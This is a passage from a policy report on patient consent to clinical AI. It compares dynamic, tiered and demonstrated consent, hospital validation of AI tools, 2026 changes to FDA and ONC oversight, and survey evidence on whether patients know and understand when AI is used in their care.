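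Dynamic consent lets people change their choices over time. The longest-running example is the CHRIS study, which has followed residents of an Alpine valley in Italy since 2011. *The Cooperative Health Research in South Tyrol (CHRIS) study* describes how participants receive a brochure at home, then watch a nine-minute film at the study centre, put questions to a study assistant and complete a consent form on a screen. They can later change their answers by logging in to a personal page or telephoning the centre. The researchers report on their work through newsletters and public talks, and can contact participants about new sub-studies.

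*Ten years of dynamic consent in the CHRIS study* (Mascalzoni, Melotti and colleagues, 2022) lists seven questions to which a participant must answer yes to join, including those on giving samples and storing data. She can choose her answers to five others and change them later. These cover sharing data with research partners, sharing through databases, further contact, the use of her samples after death or incapacity, and the return of individual results. The broad research areas are fixed, so CHRIS combines a fairly broad consent with a short list of real choices.

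### What happened when donors could choose

*Open Access Data Sharing in Genomic Research* (Pereira, Gibbs and McGuire, 2014) summarises a randomised trial of three consent forms that Amy McGuire and colleagues ran in American genomic research. The traditional, binary and tiered forms gave people different amounts of control over who could see their genetic data. Of 323 participants, 84% at first agreed to release their data in databases open to anyone. After the researchers explained all the options, including release only to approved scientists and no release at all, and let people choose again, that share fell to 53%.

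The drop of 31 percentage points shows that what many people first signed was not what they would choose from a full list. But these figures pool the three forms, so they can't show how much tiering itself contributed. The second conversation also gave people new options and a better explanation, and either could have changed their minds. People badly needed the explanation, since 54% of those surveyed had either forgotten who would see their data or not realised that open access meant anyone on the internet could see it.

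The Texas Cancer Research Biobank gave participants the option of having their data released openly, and 122 of 194 (63%) accepted. Of these, 37 received a fuller explanation at a question-and-answer session about the risks and benefits, and 14 of them then withdrew their agreement. Of the 23 who still agreed, 19 understood the arrangement well enough for the biobank to release their data. The numbers are small, and both groups were mostly very ill people who trusted their doctors. Still, the choices these participants made on a form did not reliably show what they wanted until someone had discussed the decision with them.

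The number of options people have may also affect what they accept, though they may prefer having more. *Research participants' perceptions and views on consent for biobank research*, a review, describes focus groups in which 15 people from an epilepsy study preferred several data-sharing options but were more likely to accept public release of their data when offered fewer. A hospital that offers only "AI" or "no AI" could therefore get more agreement than one that also offers a middle option, even if its patients are no more in favor of AI.

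Of the 13,393 people CHRIS recruited between 2011 and 2018, only 22, or about one in 600, changed a choice. Fourteen changes concerned whether to hear about significant findings, and eight concerned samples after death or incapacity. The median change came 18 days after the original consent, and the latest came more than five and a half years after. Mascalzoni and colleagues counted changes but not log-ins, so it is unclear from their figures how many participants looked at their page without changing anything.

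The number may be low because participants were content, forgot about the page or had little reason to revisit it. Nearly all had agreed to share data with research partners (99.7%) and through databases (98.6%). In a 2014 survey of some participants, respondents valued being able to change their choices, and people can value an option they never use. Mascalzoni and colleagues expect more changes as data sharing grows. They run the study and did no formal evaluation, so their favourable view of it needs outside confirmation.

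Participants' first answers varied much more when they were asked what should happen to their samples after death or incapacity. 86% allowed further research, 9% wanted the samples anonymised and 5% wanted them destroyed. A hospital could conclude that a choice is most worth offering where patients' answers differ.

Australian Genomics, a national research network, runs a similar platform called CTRL, where participants manage their consent online. Researchers from the network, Haas, Madelli and colleagues (2026), write in *Individuals' preferences for future biological sample and genomic data sharing* that it is largely unknown whether people in genomic research are comfortable with broad consent and every way of sharing data.

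Some patients never make the choices they are offered. In *Patient Perspectives About Decisions to Share Medical Data and Biospecimens for Research*, researchers randomly assigned patients to simple or detailed lists of items they could share, with sharing either on or off by default. Of the 1,582 people who signed up, 1,246 completed their preferences. The other fifth did not, even though they had agreed to join a study about these choices, so the share of patients who ignore a hospital's AI settings would probably be larger. The hospital would in effect decide for those patients, because it sets the default.

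### Objections to offering more choice

In a 2013 paper on passive participation in biobanks, Kristin Steinsbekk and colleagues concluded that broad consent is still a good solution. They feared that asking donors to approve each project would shift the work of ethical review onto individuals. Regular contact might also lead donors to expect personal medical benefits from research that offers none.

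The philosopher Neil Manson has questioned whether biobanks owe donors the choice that meta-consent offers. A donor may prefer one way of being asked for consent to another, but that preference alone does not oblige the biobank to satisfy it. If broad consent is already valid, biobanks need not offer a menu of consent procedures, and the burden of providing one is a reason not to. Manson's objection has less force in a hospital, where the validity of a single broad consent is in doubt.

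Mikkelsen and colleagues, who favour broad consent with regular reports, point out that consent categories that were clear at the start become harder to apply as research changes. They also doubt that one set of categories can reflect everyone's values, especially those of groups that institutions have treated badly. Categories are even harder to apply to clinical AI. A patient who refused "chatbots" in 2023 may have meant a program that answers questions on a website. Her hospital would now have to guess whether she also meant an assistant that drafts her doctor's replies.

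Besides consent fatigue, Barnes and colleagues warn of choice overload, in which a long list of options makes people less able to decide and less satisfied with what they choose. Mascalzoni and colleagues reply that critics misunderstand how dynamic consent works. Participants choose only within limits set by the study's governance, and they decide how the team should contact them. This is a fair account of CHRIS, but CHRIS avoids fatigue partly by asking for consent to broad areas of research, so it is weak evidence about a system that asks before every use.

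### Whether hospitals could offer the same choices

A biobank can honour a donor's refusal by leaving their sample out of a study. The study goes ahead with other people's samples, and the donor is no worse off. Hospital software is often harder to separate from a patient's care.

Some AI tools are easier to switch off for one patient than others. A doctor can leave the scribe's microphone off, or write a reply without opening the AI draft. A radiologist can read a mammogram with the software's marks hidden, if the viewing system allows it. It is much harder to remove one patient from a tool that organises work for a whole department. CT triage software, for example, would still move other patients' flagged scans ahead of hers. Nobody can remove AI that is built into the scanner, so refusing it means refusing the scan. CHRIS turns away anyone who says no to a use it can't separate out, but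 a hospital can't reasonably do that to someone with a suspected stroke.

Advance choices let patients decide which AI uses they accept before they are too ill to answer, but they may not have emergencies in mind when they choose. For example, a patient might tick "no AI reading of scans" while booking a routine mammogram, then arrive unconscious two years later with a possible brain haemorrhage. The hospital couldn't tell whether she meant to refuse software that might speed up her diagnosis. A useful form would ask separately about planned and emergency care.

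*Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI* notes that a right of refusal does not protect patients who have no alternative. An alternative can also get worse over time. Ploug and Holm warn of deskilling, in which doctors lose abilities that they leave to machines, and cite a study of primary care doctors who reported losing clinical knowledge and confidence after they began using electronic records. They raise deskilling to support second opinions, but it also undermines the right to refuse. A patient who asks for a human-only reading in 2035 may get it from a radiologist who has rarely worked without software. A hospital that promises this option would have to make sure some of its staff regularly work without AI.

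### A year of questions

How often a hospital would have to ask for consent depends more on the consent model than on the number of AI tools. In one year, a hypothetical patient with a chronic illness has six clinic visits with an ambient scribe, three scans that software helps to read and twelve portal messages that AI drafts. She also spends four days in hospital, where a sepsis program recalculates her risk every 15 minutes, or 96 times a day. The hospital adds or substantially changes three tools that year.

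| Consent model | When the hospital asks | Questions in the year |
|---|---|---|
| Specific consent to every run of a tool | 6 + 3 + 12 + (4 × 96) | 405 |
| Specific consent at each visit, scan, message and stay | 6 + 3 + 12 + 1 | 22 |
| Tiered consent | Once for each of four kinds of tool | 4 |
| Dynamic consent | The same four, then once for each new or changed tool | 7 |
| Meta-consent | Four questions on how to ask, then as she instructs | 9 |

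The meta-consent figure applies if she wants to be asked before each scan, once about the scribe, once about drafted messages, and never about the sepsis program. A patient who chose "every time" for everything would still get at least 22 requests.

Specific consent to every run is impossible, but asking the patient 22 times a year is feasible, if tiresome. If each conversation took the 60 to 90 seconds that Li and colleagues estimate for their layered disclosure, she would spend 22 to 33 minutes a year on AI consent. For 10,000 similar patients, that is about 3,700 to 5,500 hours, or the work of two to three full-time employees at 1,800 hours a year each. A large hospital could afford this. The patient's attention is scarcer than staff time, since by the twelfth message she will probably agree without reading. The request may also have delayed her doctor's reply.

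Four to nine questions are manageable, and the total would stay low for most healthier patients. But the number is low because tools are grouped into categories, so patients must understand the categories, and the categories must still fit when the tools change.

### Demonstrated consent

Barnes and colleagues designed demonstrated consent to keep donors informed without making them manage a list of choices. A donor first gives broad consent, with any restrictions she wants. The biobank then creates a unique digital token for her sample on a blockchain, a shared ledger that is very hard to alter. The token stores her restrictions and a record of each study that uses the sample. When a researcher requests the sample, a program releases it only if the request meets her restrictions. A chatbot with access to the study documents explains the record whenever she asks, and nobody bothers her if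 she never does. She can also change her consent or withdraw.

The proposal drew critical commentaries in the *American Journal of Bioethics* in 2025. In *On the Complexities of Enabling Demonstrated Consent*, Alexiou, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025) question both the blockchain and the chatbot. European law gives people a right to have their data erased, which is hard to reconcile with a blockchain record that nobody can alter. The chatbot may also make things up, and letting it consult the study documents reduces that risk but does not remove it. Barnes and colleagues suggest that a service provider could run the blockchain privately. Donors would then see it only through the chatbot and could not check the record themselves, so Alexiou and colleagues ask why an ordinary database would not be enough. They also doubt that such a complicated system would win the trust of communities with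 good reason to distrust medical research.

Holm and three colleagues at the University of Manchester raise a legal problem in a separate commentary in the same issue. The chatbot adapts its explanation to each donor, so two people who give the same consent may have read different accounts of what they are consenting to. In a later dispute, it may be hard to establish what each of them agreed to. A transcript would show what the chatbot wrote, but a court would still have to interpret thousands of different explanations instead of one form.

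The part of the proposal most useful in a hospital would not need a blockchain. A patient's online record could list each AI tool that contributed to her care, with the date, what the tool did and who checked it. The woman whose CT scan went through triage software could then learn of this a week later and ask about it. This would not be consent, because the scan would already be over, but it could inform her next decision. *A Survey of U.S Adults' Opinions* found that people were about equally willing to join a study under four consent models when each came with a website showing how researchers used their data. A chatbot would be an awkward way to explain the list to someone who distrusts AI, so a hospital should also offer a person to ask.

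### Where advance choices would work

The table applies the tests above to common tools. The entries are judgements about how the tools fit into care, because no trial has compared these consent models across the tools.

| Tool | Can staff leave it out for one patient? | Is there time to ask? | Is care as good without it? | Advance choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambient scribe | Yes | Yes | Usually, if the doctor has time to write the note | Workable |
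| AI-drafted messages | Yes | Yes, once in advance | Usually, though replies may be slower | Workable |
| Mental health chatbot | Yes | Yes | Only if a therapist is available | Workable with a real alternative |
| Autonomous prescription renewal | Yes | Yes | Only if a clinician can act soon enough | Workable with a real alternative |
| Software reading a routine mammogram | Yes, if a radiologist can read without it | Yes | Depends on the clinic's results with and without it | Workable in some clinics |
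| Triage of emergency scans | Only partly | Rarely | Possibly not | Unworkable |
| Sepsis alert | Difficult | Rarely | Probably not, if nurses rely on it | Unworkable |
| AI built into a scanner | No | Often | Only if another suitable machine is available | Unworkable as a separate choice |

The workable choices mostly concern tools that deal with one patient at a time and that a clinician can replace without disturbing anyone else's care. They also cover the uses most likely to provoke strong and differing reactions, such as recording patients or having a machine treat them. A hospital could list four or five of these choices on one page at registration, explain what happens if the patient leaves a box blank, and show the patient the page again when a tool's role changes.

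A hospital's consent form should offer only the choices the hospital can carry out. Rosenblat's hospital offered an opt-out from data sharing and then did not honour it. A box marked "no sepsis software" would mislead patients in the same way on a ward that screens everyone. When patients can't opt out of a tool, the hospital should instead notify them that it uses the tool.

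## The view that safety rules, not consent, must protect patients

A hospital that uses software to screen a whole ward for sepsis can tell patients about it but can't let them opt out. In their 2025 editorial, Spector-Bagdady and London argue that consent is the wrong protection in such cases. They say the software is acceptable only if there is good evidence that it is safe, effective and fair to patients, and that patients' consent can't replace this evidence.

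### Choices and features of the clinic

They begin by arguing that consent makes it permissible to do something that would otherwise be wrong, such as cutting a person open, because the patient is deciding about her own life according to her own values. They quote the legal scholar Peter Schuck, who says the right to decide is stronger the more private a choice is and the less it affects others.

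Hospitals make many decisions without asking for each patient's consent, such as how to sterilise the operating theatre and what standards to apply when buying equipment. These decisions affect everyone who comes in, so the hospital has to justify them by their benefits and fairness. Spector-Bagdady and London put the sepsis alert in this group. The depression screener is a matter for consent, because the patient can skip it.

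This view differs from risk-sorted disclosure mainly in putting the evidence first for both tools. In the *JAMA* framework, a high remaining risk can move a tool from notice to consent, while Spector-Bagdady and London treat a risk that the evidence doesn't justify as a reason not to use the tool at all. They accept Cohen's point that a reasonable patient would want to know if her doctor had no good reason to trust the software, but they argue that a doctor with credible reason to think a tool is faulty should not ask anyone to consent to it.

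Drug trials support the argument, even though they ask patients to accept unproven treatments, because a committee must judge the risks reasonable before anyone asks a patient to enrol. But they also show that "unproven" and "faulty" are different. A tool that did well in other hospitals but has never been tested in this one is somewhere in between, and much hospital AI is probably in that position. The editorial requires "sufficient" evidence without specifying how much that is, and the answer depends partly on the alternative. A rural emergency department with no radiologist at night might reasonably use a scan reader that a teaching hospital would reject.

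Safety standards involve value judgements too. If a hospital lowers the risk score at which its sepsis alert fires, it will miss fewer cases but send nurses to more patients who don't have sepsis. No patient can set that threshold for herself, because the nurses' time is shared. Spector-Bagdady and London say such features should not be "blind to patient preferences", which is a reason to include patients on the committee that sets the threshold.

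### Front-door consent

Spector-Bagdady and London use the term "front-door consent" for the standard, non-negotiable forms that patients must accept to receive care at a clinic. The forms cover billing, security and state-mandated disclosures, and patients accept them before anyone has proposed a treatment. Few people read or understand the forms because they are long and complex, and the editorial calls the resulting consent coerced and often unwitting.

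Clause 10 of the South County form fits this description well. Clause 11 is on the same form but lets patients withdraw from the scribe, so the problem is the lack of an alternative, not where the patient signs. "Coerced" seems too strong for someone booking a routine scan in a city with several hospitals, though it is about right for someone who arrives with chest pain. "Unwitting" probably applies to both patients.

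### Telling patients without asking them

The argument removes a reason for asking patients to consent to the sepsis alert, but a hospital that accepts the argument could still owe its patients an honest account of the software it uses. Spector-Bagdady and London explicitly set aside what hospitals should disclose. They claim only that disclosure doesn't lower the standard a tool must meet.

Ellertson and Sharp (2025), in *Challenges in Pursuing AI Transparency*, warn that patients may take secrecy for arrogance or self-interest. They also doubt that a hospital could disclose every use of AI, and ask whether every bottle of hand sanitiser would need a label if the hospital used AI to choose the supplier. Their more useful example is a diagnostic model that could either produce a diagnosis from the patient's scans or run in the background and flag only those cases where its result differs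 from what the doctor has entered. Patients might be comfortable with one use and not the other, so they would learn very little from the name of the product.

The view is harder to defend for a patient who would choose another hospital. Spector-Bagdady and London grant that patients have a valid interest in choosing a clinic's general environment "if they have options", such as an academic medical centre or a religiously affiliated institution. The same reasoning applies to AI. A woman planning a knee replacement who can't opt out of one hospital's sepsis alert can have the operation at another. To compare hospitals, she needs information before she arrives, including how well each hospital's AI tools perform, since most hospitals will have some.

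This does nothing for a patient who arrives by ambulance or lives near only one hospital. She depends entirely on the hospital's own checks.

### How many hospitals test their tools

Broad consent backed by oversight also relies on those checks. The best evidence on them comes from the American Hospital Association's 2024 survey, which asked hospitals what share of their predictive models had been evaluated on data from their own hospital or health system. Chang and colleagues found that 82% of hospitals using predictive AI had tested at least some models for accuracy and 74% had tested some for bias. The table uses a stricter measure, the share of hospitals that had checked all or most of their models.

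| Hospitals using predictive AI, 2024 | Accuracy | Bias | Monitoring after installation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 71% | 57% | 58% |
| Part of a multi-hospital system | 76% | 62% | 62% |
| Independent | 41% | 31% | 38% |
| Critical access (very small and remote) | 59% | 47% | 47% |

The share of hospitals testing all or most of their models for bias has risen from 44% in 2023. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* also reported the 2023 figure, which appears to be the source of Donahue's "fewer than half". That description is now out of date for hospitals as a whole but still true of independent ones.

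Many hospitals don't do all three checks. Everson and colleagues used the same survey but also counted hospitals whose models are outside the electronic record. They found that 47% did all three checks for most of their models and 33% did none. Of the hospitals that did none, 28% were already using generative AI.

The "don't know" answers are also worrying. The survey went to the person who knew most about each hospital's health IT, usually the chief information officer, yet 21% didn't know whether their hospital tested its models for bias, and 15% didn't know whether it tested them for accuracy. Some of these hospitals may well test their models, but they can hardly ask patients to trust testing that their own IT chiefs can't confirm.

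Even the favorable answers are weaker evidence than they seem. About half of hospitals responded, and they described their own work. A hospital in a large system could count a test done on patients at another hospital in the system. The survey did not cover what the tests found or whether any hospital had withdrawn a tool as a result. Its questions about testing were limited to predictive models, so it doesn't show how hospitals test ambient scribes or drafted messages.

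A smaller survey suggests why testing is difficult. In Healthcare Innovation's *Survey*, 92% of 25 health-system executives said they evaluate outside vendors' AI before using it, but only 11 had a data platform or other environment to test it in. Some said that validation is hard when the AI is embedded in a vendor's platform. Money is probably part of the problem too. Advisory Board (2025) describes a consultancy's survey in which small hospitals gave AI governance and safety a median of 2.3% of the relevant budgets, compared with 6.8% at large systems.

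*Exploring the Ethical and Practical Considerations of Artificial Intelligence* describes Texas focus groups in which participants discussed a widely sold sepsis model as a failure. According to the study, poor validation across different settings can exhaust staff with alarms and make them distrust later tools. A nurse who has learned to ignore alerts is less able to protect patients.

### Who approves them

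Most hospitals hold someone accountable for evaluating predictive AI. Chang and colleagues found that 66% had a committee or task force specifically for predictive AI, and 74% held more than one person or body accountable for evaluating models. Only 3% chose none of the options listed. However, those accountable for evaluating a tool may lack the power to reject it, and the survey did not ask about that power. Where several bodies are accountable, they might check each other's work, or each might assume that another has done the evaluation.

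Hospitals also govern AI in different ways. *Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model* cites interviews at academic medical centres that found three patterns of governance, labelled well-defined, emerging and interpersonal. Even these centres, which generally have more expertise than other hospitals, did not all have a well-defined process. The American Hospital Association, the hospitals' own trade body, accepts in *4 Actions to Close Hospitals' Predictive AI Gap* (2025) that the variation in how deeply hospitals evaluate AI shows a need for clearer governance.

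Accreditation might supply safety rules for AI. The Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, issued nonbinding guidance in September 2025 with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), an industry group. The guidance covers governance, privacy and transparency, data security, safety event reporting, and risk and bias assessment, according to Yoo, Ratican and colleagues in *Joint Commission and CHAI Release Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*. It also calls for hospital policies on local validation and monitoring, as 24x7's *Joint Commission, CHAI Release Initial Guidance* reports.

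In 2026 the Joint Commission added a certification in the responsible use of AI, and CHAI published detailed playbooks to accompany it. Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification* lists five areas the certification covers, including risk and bias reduction, safety and performance monitoring, and staff training. Certification shows outsiders that a hospital has a process for using AI responsibly, which a line on a consent form cannot show.

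But certification is voluntary, and the Joint Commission does not assess individual AI products. The law firm Hooper Lundy & Bookman points out that it also does not assess whether a hospital is using them for appropriate purposes. A certified hospital could still run a sepsis alert that performs badly on its patients. Voluntary schemes also tend to attract institutions that already do well, and the independent hospitals that test least may be the last to apply.

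### Federal oversight in 2026

The Food and Drug Administration has not approved much of the software that supports clinical decisions, though patients might assume that it has approved any software that influences their treatment. Under a 2016 law, software is not a medical device if it meets four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals, it must work with ordinary medical information, and it must support a health professional's decision. It must also let the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that she doesn't rely mainly on the software.

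The program that marks shadows on a chest X-ray is a device because it analyses an image. Many tools that work from the patient's record are not devices, and in January 2026 the FDA relaxed its approach to some that are. It had previously held that software should offer several options, to preserve the clinician's independent judgement. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains that the agency now intends not to enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is "clinically appropriate" and the software meets the other conditions. The FDA did not define "clinically appropriate". Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) adds that the agency has not changed its reading of the law, so it still considers these products devices.

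The change matters for consent because a single recommendation is easier to accept without thinking than a list of options. The FDA relies on clinicians to review the basis for the recommendation, but nobody outside the hospital checks whether they have time to do so.

It is unclear whether the FDA still regulates sepsis alerts as devices. According to The National Law Review, the agency dropped its statement that software for time-critical decisions fails the third condition, on supporting a professional's decision. But Orrick's *FDA Eases Oversight for AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support Software and Wearables* (2026) describes the agency as keeping its oversight of software that influences time-critical care. Arnall Golden Gregory's *(Don’t Fear) the Regulator* also gives examples in which software that estimates future heart risk from blood pressure, smoking history and similar data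 can escape regulation, but software that predicts an imminent event is a device. Sepsis within hours sounds imminent, so software that predicts it is probably still a device.

Federal rules on transparency are about to weaken as well. Since January 2025, makers of certified health-record software have had to give users 31 facts about each predictive tool they supply. These "source attributes" include who built and paid for the tool, what data it was trained on, its known risks and how well it performed in validation. The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) calls this the first federal transparency requirement for predictive AI in certified records. The California Attorney General (2026) compared it to a nutrition label.

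The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs the certification programme, abolished the label in a rule it finalised in October 2026. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) gives the effective date as 28 December. The rule also ends the developers' duty to apply risk management to these tools. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026) presents the cuts to the certification programme as a way to reduce the burden on developers and support innovation. The agency also found that clinicians rarely opened the labels during care, and argued that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the FDA and the federal rule against discrimination.

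The point about clinicians is fair, but they were not the label's only intended readers. A large majority of commenters on the proposal opposed the removal, and some said the label was really for hospital procurement, governance and safety teams. A committee could read it before approving a tool and later compare the vendor's figures with its own.

ONC's other argument is weaker, because the FDA doesn't review many of the tools in question and had narrowed its enforcement nine months earlier. For those tools, as Nonalgorithmic points out, the only federal protection left is the nondiscrimination rule, which doesn't address a tool that is equally inaccurate for everyone. Hospitals can still demand the 31 facts in their contracts, but a small independent hospital may lack a large system's bargaining power and have to accept what the vendor offers.

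### How this compares with biobank review

A review board must find that a study is within the scope of the consent before a scientist can reuse samples under the federal broad consent option. A hospital that switches on a sepsis alert generally needs no such finding, because review boards examine only what counts as research, as Relias Media's *IRBs Are Reviewing Artificial Intelligence Research, Outside Expertise Needed* explains. A study of old samples that will never affect the donors' care can therefore get more outside scrutiny than software that affects a patient's current treatment. Friesen and colleagues, whose recommendations Relias Media describes, would instead use risk and uncertainty to decide what needs review, which would require a change in regulation.

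Hospitals shouldn't simply copy research review, though. According to Stanford University slides on the governance of clinical AI, a review board considers whether risks are minimised and reasonable, whether participants give informed consent, and whether researchers select them fairly. These criteria all concern the people in the study. Federal rules tell boards not to weigh the long-range effects of applying the knowledge a study produces, but with hospital software, the effect on later patients is the main thing to examine. Boards also read study protocols without testing any product.

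A review board's independence and authority are worth copying. The board must have at least one member with no other tie to the institution, members can't vote on their own projects, and the board can stop a study it has already approved. Stanford Health Care has a similar process for clinical AI. Every system proposed for use there must be assessed for fairness, usefulness and reliability. An ethics team interviews the people the system would affect, and a committee reviews the results. Few hospitals have an ethics team available to do this.

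### What a hospital would need to show

If a hospital wants patients to accept its sepsis alert because of how the hospital oversees it, the hospital should be able to name the committee that approved the alert, identify members who had no part in buying it, and give an example of a tool the committee rejected or withdrew. It should publish how many of last year's sepsis patients the alert caught, how many of those the nurses had already noticed, how many alerts were false, and whether the results differed between groups of patients. It also needs a rule for retesting the alert after each update, and someone on duty who can switch it off.

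The hospital should also have evidence that its clinicians correct the software. Medicare figures show how informative such evidence can be, although they concern payment, not diagnosis. Nonalgorithmic reports that in a pilot using AI to review treatment requests, the software approved 62% of requests in Texas, and the figure rose to 84% after human clinical review. Reviewers therefore approved more than half of the requests that the software had not. A hospital that recorded how often its radiologists and nurses overruled a tool, and who turned out to be right, could tell patients how much the human check helps.

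A small hospital may treat too few patients to validate an AI tool alone, however conscientious its committee is. If it treats 20 patients for sepsis in a year and its alert catches 16 of them, the observed detection rate is 80%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from below 60% to above 90%. If a fifth of those patients belong to one ethnic group, a test for bias against that group would include only four people. Such a hospital would have to pool results with similar hospitals or rely on an outside body, such as the patient intermediaries that the Stanford commentary calls for.

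Until it has such results, the hospital could run the alert silently and compare its results with what nurses find, or study it as research with a review board's approval. If it uses the alert in the meantime because the alternative is worse, it should tell patients that the tool has not been tested there and have nurses keep screening every patient themselves.

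## What patients know and understand

A hospital's warning that it has not tested its sepsis alert helps only the patients who read and understand it, and the same is true of a consent form. A patient can leave the choice of tools to her doctor without knowing what they are, as in the forceps case, but agreeing to a clause about AI presupposes that she has some idea what she is accepting. Most patients want to hear about AI in their care, but it is much less clear whether they would understand the information or could act on it.

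### Whether patients know that AI is used

In June 2026 the Pew Research Center asked 3,488 US adults whether, to the best of their knowledge, a doctor or other provider had ever used AI in their healthcare. Of these, 16% said yes, 37% said no and 46% were not sure (Yam, Pasquini and Kikuchi, 2026, *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare*). People with a postgraduate degree were more likely to say yes (25%) than people with a high school diploma or less (11%), but about as likely to be unsure.

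Pew asked the 16% how well they understood the way their providers had used AI. Of these, 22% said extremely or very well, 44% somewhat well, and 32% not too well or not at all. So only about 3.5% of all adults both knew of AI in their care and felt they understood its use at least very well.

These figures are far below the 81% of hospitals and 72% of physicians that report using AI, but a hospital or physician counts as a user with just one tool, whereas Pew's respondents answered only for their own care. A healthy man who last saw a doctor in 2021 may be right to say that nobody has used AI on him. People also differ in what they call AI, and a patient may think of a sepsis score as part of the monitor. The gap between 16% and 81% therefore doesn't measure how many patients are mistaken. To find that out, researchers would have to check patients' answers against a record of the AI tools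 used in their care.

Some of the 37% who said no are probably wrong, given how many hospitals use these tools. Their mistake matters more for consent than the uncertainty of the 46%, because someone who is sure that no AI is involved has no reason to ask about it.

Smaller surveys suggest that many people have heard of AI without knowing what it does in medicine. *Patient perspectives about deployment of artificial intelligence decision support tools* surveyed patients at a San Francisco hospital and found that 84% were familiar with commercial uses of AI, but only 43% had heard of its use in diagnosis and 40% of its use in predicting illness or death. Only 5% of invited patients took part, and most were comfortable with technology, so awareness among the hospital's other patients may well be lower. *Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging* found that 67% of patients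 said they had little or no knowledge of AI in medicine. Among those of high socioeconomic status, 55% claimed at least some knowledge, compared with 17% of those of low status. A phrase like "AI-assisted diagnostics" on an admission form will therefore mean almost nothing to some patients, and those patients will tend to be poorer.

### What patients want to be told

In the Pew survey, 72% of adults said it was extremely or very important that a provider tell them about any use of AI in their care. Another 16% called it somewhat important, and 7% called it not too or not at all important.

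| Task | Provider should tell me | No need to tell me | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysing medical scans | 81% | 10% | 9% |
| Making a diagnosis | 81% | 10% | 9% |
| Explaining lab results | 80% | 11% | 9% |
| Taking notes during an appointment | 72% | 18% | 9% |
| Ordering prescription refills from a pharmacy | 64% | 25% | 10% |
| Scheduling an appointment | 56% | 33% | 10% |

The order is much the same as in risk-sorted disclosure, with diagnosis at the top and scheduling at the bottom. But the frameworks of Mello and colleagues and of Rose and Shapiro would leave patients uninformed about most administrative software, and a majority of Pew's respondents wanted to be told even about that. Pew asked about each task separately, so respondents could say yes to a notice about scheduling without having to weigh the time it would take to read or the chance that it would make them overlook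 a notice about a scan.

Patients' answers also depend on how researchers ask the question. Kathiramalai, Davis and Schaller (2026), in *Patient Attitudes Towards Ambient Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Consultations*, surveyed 55 people in the waiting room of an English fracture clinic. Of the 54 who answered the questions about consent, 28 wanted to be told if the doctor was using an ambient scribe, 13 didn't mind and 13 preferred not to be told. Pew's 72% for note-taking probably includes many people who would have chosen "don't mind" if Pew had offered that option.

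White adults in the Pew survey were more likely than Black or Hispanic adults to want to be told about AI in scans, diagnoses and lab results. A hospital shouldn't conclude that Black and Hispanic patients need the information less, since a tool that works worse for some ethnic groups may put them at greater risk.

Patients also care about when they are told. In the focus groups described in *Patient Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, many wanted to know before anyone used the tool, and one wanted time to think about it before seeing the doctor. A form at the front desk reaches patients before the tool is used, but it leaves them little time to think.

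### Who reads the form

Researchers have rarely studied who reads a general consent to treatment. The closest evidence comes from *Quality of an Informed Consent Prior to a Surgical Intervention*, a survey of 400 patients at a teaching hospital. Of these patients, 95.8% said they had signed a document allowing all kinds of treatment during their stay, yet 52.3% could not name their operation and 22.7% said nobody had given them any information about it. Four-fifths of the patients were men and most were in their twenties, so the exact figures may not hold elsewhere. Still, if half the patients could not name their operation, very few patients are likely to remember a consent clause about software.

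Patients are somewhat more likely to read forms for a particular procedure, though many skip those as well. At a Spanish hospital, García-Álvarez and García-Sánchez (2024), in *Readability and Comprehension of Anesthesia Informed Consent Forms*, found that 44.2% of patients chose not to read the anaesthesia form, mainly because they had had the same anaesthetic before. In a Polish trial, *Impact of video-based incentive on patient willingness to read the informed consent*, 18 of 53 patients in the control group read the whole surgical form, compared with 41 of the 49 who first watched a video. That is a large effect for a cheap measure, but all these patients were about to have an operation. A video about AI at registration may not hold the attention of patients who have come about something minor, such as a sore throat.

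Shortening a consent form may not lead more people to read it. *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Short and Standard-Length Consent Forms* compared two forms for a Japanese genetic study. Among people who agreed to take part, 53% of those given the short form and 47% of those given the standard one had read at least half of it, a difference that was not statistically significant.

The closest parallel to an AI clause on an admission form is the opt-out used by BioVU, Vanderbilt University's biobank. According to *Mining Electronic Health Records in the Genomics Era*, patients could keep their DNA out of the biobank by ticking a box on the standard consent-to-treatment form, and more than 90% left it blank. *Incorporating Biobank Consent into a Healthcare Setting* (Kasperbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2020) cites a study which found that after three years of this arrangement, most patients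 did not know the biobank existed. Most of the apparent acceptance therefore came from people who did not know there was anything to accept. An AI opt-out on the same form would probably produce a similarly high acceptance rate, with as little evidence that patients knew what they had accepted.

People who consent often forget that they did. *Research participants' perceptions and views on consent for biobank research* reports that only 64.5% of participants in a Swedish biobank knew they had agreed to give a blood sample, and 31.6% knew they could withdraw. The others may have understood this when they consented, but a right to withdraw is much less useful to people who don't remember it.

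### What happened in Lausanne

Since 2012, Lausanne University Hospital has asked patients for "general consent", which is permission to use their health data and samples in future research. It does not cover treatment. The hospital's experience is useful because it asks patients in general, not just study volunteers, and records those who never answer.

Allenbach, Kramer and colleagues, in *General consent*, analysed the records of 178,223 patients from 2012 to 2022. In the spring of 2022, they also posted a six-page questionnaire with the consent form to 13,798 patients who had visited the hospital. Of the 2,445 whose replies were usable, 60% gave their own understanding the top score on all twelve statements about the form. But 70% of these respondents had agreed to the research or meant to, whereas among all patients who received the form in those months, 34% agreed, 11% refused and 54%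 didn't reply. The 60% therefore describes a group more favourable to the research than patients in general.

Patients' telephone calls, emails and letters to the hospital suggest a poorer understanding. In 350 of the 4,737 communications over almost three years, patients asked why they had received the form, and in 320 they asked for help understanding it or filling it in. They were especially unsure what would happen if they didn't answer. Swiss law sometimes lets researchers use the data of people who haven't replied, so some patients who thought ignoring the form kept them out of research may have been wrong.

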